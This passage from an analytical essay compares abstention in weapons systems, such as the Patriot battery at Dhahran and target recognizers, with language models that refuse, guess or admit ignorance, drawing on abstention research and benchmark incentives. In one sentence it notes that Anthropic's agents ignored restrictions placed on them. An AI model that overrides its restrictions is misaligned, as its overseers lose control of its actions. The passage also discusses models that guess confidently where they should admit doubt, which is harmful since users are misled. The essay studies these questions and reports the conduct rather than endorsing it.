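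Air Force researchers Kashani Motlagh, Anderson and Scherreik (2025) have worked on that separately. In *Selective LLM Training with Reject Options*, they train an extra output alongside a language model to decide whether the model should answer a prompt or pass it to a person or a backup system. The training includes artificial examples of unusual prompts. They also discuss connecting the system to command-and-control software, which staff use to direct forces. They claim an eightfold gain in usefulness to analysts on unfamiliar prompts. Such a figure depends on how heavily a wrong answer is penalized relative to a referral, and a large multiple is easier to reach from a low starting point.

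A military can consistently want a language model that admits ignorance but does not refuse requests. However, a model declines to answer both when it refuses and when it admits ignorance, so training that removes refusals might also make it guess more. A buyer who asks for such training should measure how often the model guesses before and after.

### Which lessons carry over

The weapons cases suggest that abstaining is an action that can itself do harm, as when the Patriot battery at Dhahran did not fire. Research on chatbots sometimes assigns abstaining no penalty. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for systems that check scientific claims, and treats endorsing a false claim as the worst error. With no penalty for abstaining, Chow's rule would allow an answer only when the system was certain. The paper instead compares error rates at different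 acceptance rates, and finds that withholding low-confidence answers cuts errors substantially across six models. Assuming no penalty is reasonable for a scientific claim that can wait a week, but not for an agent halfway through moving a company's records. The lesson from the weapons cases therefore holds generally, though the harm from abstaining can be close to zero.

A system also seems to need a fallback fixed beforehand. Davidov and colleagues' rule requires someone to give the fallback a value first, and robots that ask for help need someone to ask. But a fallback chosen in advance can still fail, so designers have to test it too. Patriot's standby rule was such a fallback, and a misunderstanding about lifting it led to the second shootdown. Anthropic's agents might have ignored a prepared fallback as they ignored the restrictions.

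The claim that self-reported doubt fails along with the model needs qualification. It fits the Air Force's missile test, in which the recognizer was confident but mostly wrong. But the work on unanswerable questions and the probe in *Knowing When to Quit* both found useful information inside models that was missing from their answers. Reading a model's internal activity can help when the model represents the problem but does not report it, although it cannot help if a harvester produces the same internal pattern as a tank.

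An independent check is another way to avoid relying on a model's own report. Abdaljalil and colleagues break a claim into conditions and use a separate model to compare each one with the evidence. Their confidence score is the margin of the clearest essential condition, so if one has a margin of 0.95 and another 0.30, the score is 0.95. This makes sense for rejecting a claim, since one clear contradiction is enough. For a strike, the score could be high because the model is certain about the tank, even if it is unsure whether people are standing beside it, so a weapon should use the lowest margin instead.

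The last possible lesson is that whoever suffers from missed actions shapes the threshold for acting. A commander notices when a tank escapes, while the people on a bus that could be mistaken for a target have no say in the threshold. Developers likewise score lower on tests when their models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about tests as Kalai and colleagues, but added that attempts that may fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software.

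Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because developers facing much the same public tests have produced models with guessing rates from 4% to 59%. Incentives can also be changed. In its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on its factual test and 5% to not guessing. A model that cut its guessing rate from 59% to 11%, with nothing else changed, would gain about 2.4 points, and only three points separated the top three models when this version of the index began. For weapons, the equivalent would be a limit on false engagements set by someone who is not responsible for missed targets.

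### Where the comparison breaks down

A chatbot can usually decline to answer without doing much harm, because the user can look elsewhere, though there are exceptions, such as a question about an overdose. A ship's gun facing a missile has no such safe default, and even a drone that does not attack a tank may leave troops exposed to it. Evidence that chatbots benefit from abstaining more often therefore does not show that every weapon would.

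A weapon's recognizer is easier to test than a language model because it has a fixed list of labels. Engineers can show it 3,000 buses and count how many it labels as tanks. A language model can be wrong in many ways and phrase each of them differently, so its graders are often other language models. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

The fixed list is also a weakness. It has no entry for a combine harvester, for example, which a general model that handles images might identify. Such a model could serve as a second check that can cancel a strike but never start one. Testers could still measure how often it wrongly cancels strikes on known targets, but they could not list in advance everything it might fail to recognize.
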